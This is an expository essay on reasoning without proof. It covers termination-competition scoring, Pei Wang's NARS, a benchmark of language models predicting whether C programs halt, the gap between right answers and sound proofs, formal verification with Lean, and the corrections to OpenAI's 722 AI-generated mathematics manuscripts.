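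The contest's scoring penalizes wrong answers far more than it rewards correct ones (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*). A correct "terminates" earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32. A correct "does not terminate" earns 1 point if it comes with a valid description of an endless run, and a wrong one loses 16. "Unknown" scores zero. By the threshold rule for acting without proof, an entrant should give either answer only if it is more than 94% likely to be right. One older tool, Graves-CPA, finished the 2026 contest with −994 points.

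A sound method can still produce false answers if its implementation has a bug. In the July 2026 termination competition, AProVE produced a faulty termination proof, and KoAT and VeryMax gave conflicting answers that nobody could reconcile (Frohn, 2026, *termCOMP ’26*). Because such errors are possible, some categories have required a separate certifier to check the tools' output since 2007 (listed in Termination Portal's *Termination Competition*). One certifier, CeTA, is itself a verified program and won first place for checking in a contest described in University of Innsbruck's *Certificates of winners*. But checking loses some answers. Frohn noted many failed certificates, perhaps because the system stopped one prover while it was still printing its proof.

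### Keeping every conclusion open

The computer scientist Pei Wang starts from the assumption that an intelligent system always has too little knowledge and too little time. Questions arrive at any moment, often ones for which the system has no complete method, and it must answer with what it has. His system NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, attaches two numbers to each conclusion. If $w$ is the amount of relevant evidence and $w^+$ the part that supports the conclusion, then

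$$\text{frequency} = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{w}{w + k},$$

where $k$ is a constant, usually 1. If 18 of 20 programs in a folder have halted, "programs in this folder halt" has frequency 0.9 and confidence 0.95. If 30 more programs all halt, the frequency rises to 0.96 and the confidence to 0.98. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change the conclusion.

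In *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Wang argued that the classical limits do not count against such a system. His case runs roughly as follows:

1. Gödel's theorem concerns systems that derive theorems from fixed axioms. NARS draws its conclusions from experience and can withdraw any of them.
2. The halting theorem concerns an algorithm that must give the right answer to every question in a family. NARS has no algorithm for the family. It deals with each question using whatever knowledge and time it has, and may answer the same question differently tomorrow.
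3. A system that never promised to be right in every case loses nothing when a theorem shows that no system can be.

A critic can answer that NARS is still a program running on a computer. If we fix its past experience and the time it has to reply, it becomes an ordinary halting checker, and the halting proof shows how to construct a program that it gets wrong or leaves unanswered. Revising answers later doesn't remove the problem, because for some questions, such as whether a program prints infinitely many digits, no computable method eventually settles on the right answer in every case. Wang accepts that NARS is an ordinary program at the level of machine instructions, but argues that nobody should judge it as a proposed solution to the halting problem.

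The theorems apply to NARS, as the critic says, but Wang is right that they rule out only something he doesn't want. The greater problem with his design is that neither frequency nor confidence shows whether the next program resembles past ones. Frequency describes the past cases, and confidence describes how many there were. If the next program counts to $10^{100}$ before stopping, the evidence from the folder is of little use.

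Long arguments also become weak in NARS, as they do whenever the premises are only probable. When NARS combines two premises by deduction, it multiplies their confidences. A conclusion that rests on twenty premises, each with confidence 0.95, therefore has a confidence of only 0.36, even if every premise has frequency 1.

### Language models on the halting problem

Language models can also answer without proof. Sultan and colleagues tested five of them on the 2,328 termination tasks of SV-COMP 2025. The models had to predict whether a C program stops on every input. If they predicted that it doesn't, they also had to describe an endless run as a graph of program states, called a witness, which a separate tool checked.

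About 66% of the programs terminate. Always answering "terminates" would be right for those, but would lose almost ten points per task on average. To let the models abstain, the researchers drew ten answers from the same model and accepted the verdict only if all ten agreed.

| Model | F1 score for non-terminating programs, single answers | Correct "does not terminate" answers with a valid witness | Tasks left open by the vote | Competition score with the vote |
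|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.97 | 41% | 3% | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 41% | 8% | 3,448 |
| CWM | 0.80 | 31% | 22% | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 25% | 23% | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 27% | 30% | 546 |

The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of the model's "does not terminate" answers that are right with the share of non-terminating programs it finds. With the vote, the two best models would have finished behind only PROTON in the 2025 competition, although they used far more computing power than the competition's rules allow. The vote helped weaker models most, raising Qwen3-32B from 225 points to 2,895 and GPT-4o from −5,145 to 546.

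Agreement among ten answers shows that a model is consistent, but if it misreads a program the same way every time, voting won't correct the mistake. The scores also apply only to programs like these. GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once, and all the models did worse on longer code. Renaming functions and variables made no difference, which suggests that the models had not simply memorised the answers. Sultan and colleagues did not test programs rewritten to mislead a model. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

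GPT-5 was usually right when it said that a program runs forever, but it gave no valid witness for more than half of these correct verdicts. Under the competition rules, this reduced the average score for a correct verdict to 0.41 points, so a verdict must be about 97.5% likely to be right, rather than 94%, to be worth giving.

The unusual witness format may explain some of the failures. On 40 short programs, the researchers asked for a condition on the inputs instead of a graph, such as "$x$ is negative and $y$ is zero". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right condition in 87% of single attempts, compared with 80% for the graph. On 40 more programs whose conditions involve products or squares, it was right in 77% of attempts. Since it could usually draw the graph for short programs, the main difficulty seems to be long and complicated programs.

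### Right answers, wrong proofs

Mathematical problems show the same gap. Suppose a problem asks for the largest constant $C$ such that

$$a^2 + b^2 + c^2 \ge C\,(ab + bc + ca)$$

for all positive numbers. Trying $a = b = c$ shows that $C$ cannot exceed 1, and 1 is the right answer. But one trial does not prove that the inequality holds for all other numbers when $C = 1$. The proof needs a further observation, that the left side minus the right side is then half of $(a-b)^2 + (b-c)^2 + (c-a)^2$, which is never negative.

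In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), Jiayi Sheng and colleagues tested 29 language models on inequality problems and marked both the final answer and the steps. Accuracy was up to 65.5 percentage points lower when every step had to be sound than when only the final answer counted. Even leading models such as o1 solved fewer than 10% of the problems with every step sound.

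Models have improved a great deal since then. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where judges mark proofs, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Research problems are harder to mark. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten of them in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), it warned that experts would have to determine whether the proofs were correct.

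### Why checking is easier than finding

A proof assistant such as Lean can take over much of this review. A formal proof is a text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The checker compares each line with the rules, and it finishes because the text is finite. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many failed attempts came before it.

Finding a proof has no such limit. With 100 symbols there are $100^n$ texts of length $n$, and no formula gives a length at which a searcher can give up. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement, a length within which a proof must appear if there is one. Checking every text up to that length would then solve the halting problem, because sound axioms of arithmetic prove that a program halts if and only if it does halt.

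A system that combines free guessing with a strict checker asserts only what it has proved. When its search fails, it has to abstain, as a termination prover does, but it may find proofs sooner. Levin search also checks its guesses, but it tries programs in an order fixed by length and running time, while a language model can start with ideas that have worked on similar problems.

Termination provers have begun to use language models this way. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* describes an earlier system, LOOPY, that uses a language model to generate invariants and candidate ranking functions. A 2025 version of PROTON, cited in *KoAT* (2026), uses a fine-tuned language model to find ranking functions. For the first loop above, a model might give $x$ as the quantity that shrinks but omit the condition on $y$. A checker would reject this answer, so the mistake would only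 waste time.

Translating an argument into Lean takes work, though it can be quicker than finding the argument. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. Its model took about 88 hours to develop the argument and 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

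### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that no odd number above 1 is perfect, but defines a perfect number as one equal to the sum of all its divisors, forgetting to exclude the number itself. The divisors of any $n$ above 1 include 1 and $n$, so they add up to at least $n + 1$. No number above 1 meets this definition, so Lean would accept a proof of a few lines. Testing the definition on 6, a known perfect number, would expose the mistake.

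A correct proof can also rest on assumptions that don't hold for the machine running the program. Suppose a loop adds 1 to $i$ as long as $i$ is at most $n$. In ordinary arithmetic, $n - i + 1$ is positive and falls on every pass, so the loop stops. But if the machine stores $i$ in eight bits, adding 1 to 255 gives 0, so with $n = 255$ the condition always holds and the loop never ends. The proof is valid, but it assumes that $i$ can grow without limit, which is false on this machine. For a robot, the assumptions include the weight of its load and the grip of its wheels, which no proof assistant can check.

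### The 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof. In Lean, the word "sorry" marks an unproved step, and Quartz (2026) reported that the ten proofs contained none. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model produced the mathematical arguments, and that the company helped to formalise them and takes responsibility for their correctness.

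The next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model produced them in an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors, and promised to keep earlier versions public when it corrected them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. By late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

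The first corrections came within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit.

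Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that is a lower limit on the error rate because most of the manuscripts had not been independently reviewed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof. Human review is slow, and poor writing slows it further. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to release the work, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

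Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Readers need this information to judge the unchecked results. Suppose a model receives 4,000 problems, solves 350 correctly and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 50. Only 1.25% of its attempts are misleading, but 12.5% of the 400 apparent solutions are wrong. If the model had solved only 50 problems and produced the same 50 wrong proofs, half of the apparent solutions would be wrong. Readers of an unformalised manuscript therefore need to know how often the model solves problems of that difficulty and how often it makes a convincing mistake. They don't need either number for a Lean proof, though they still have to read the formal statement.
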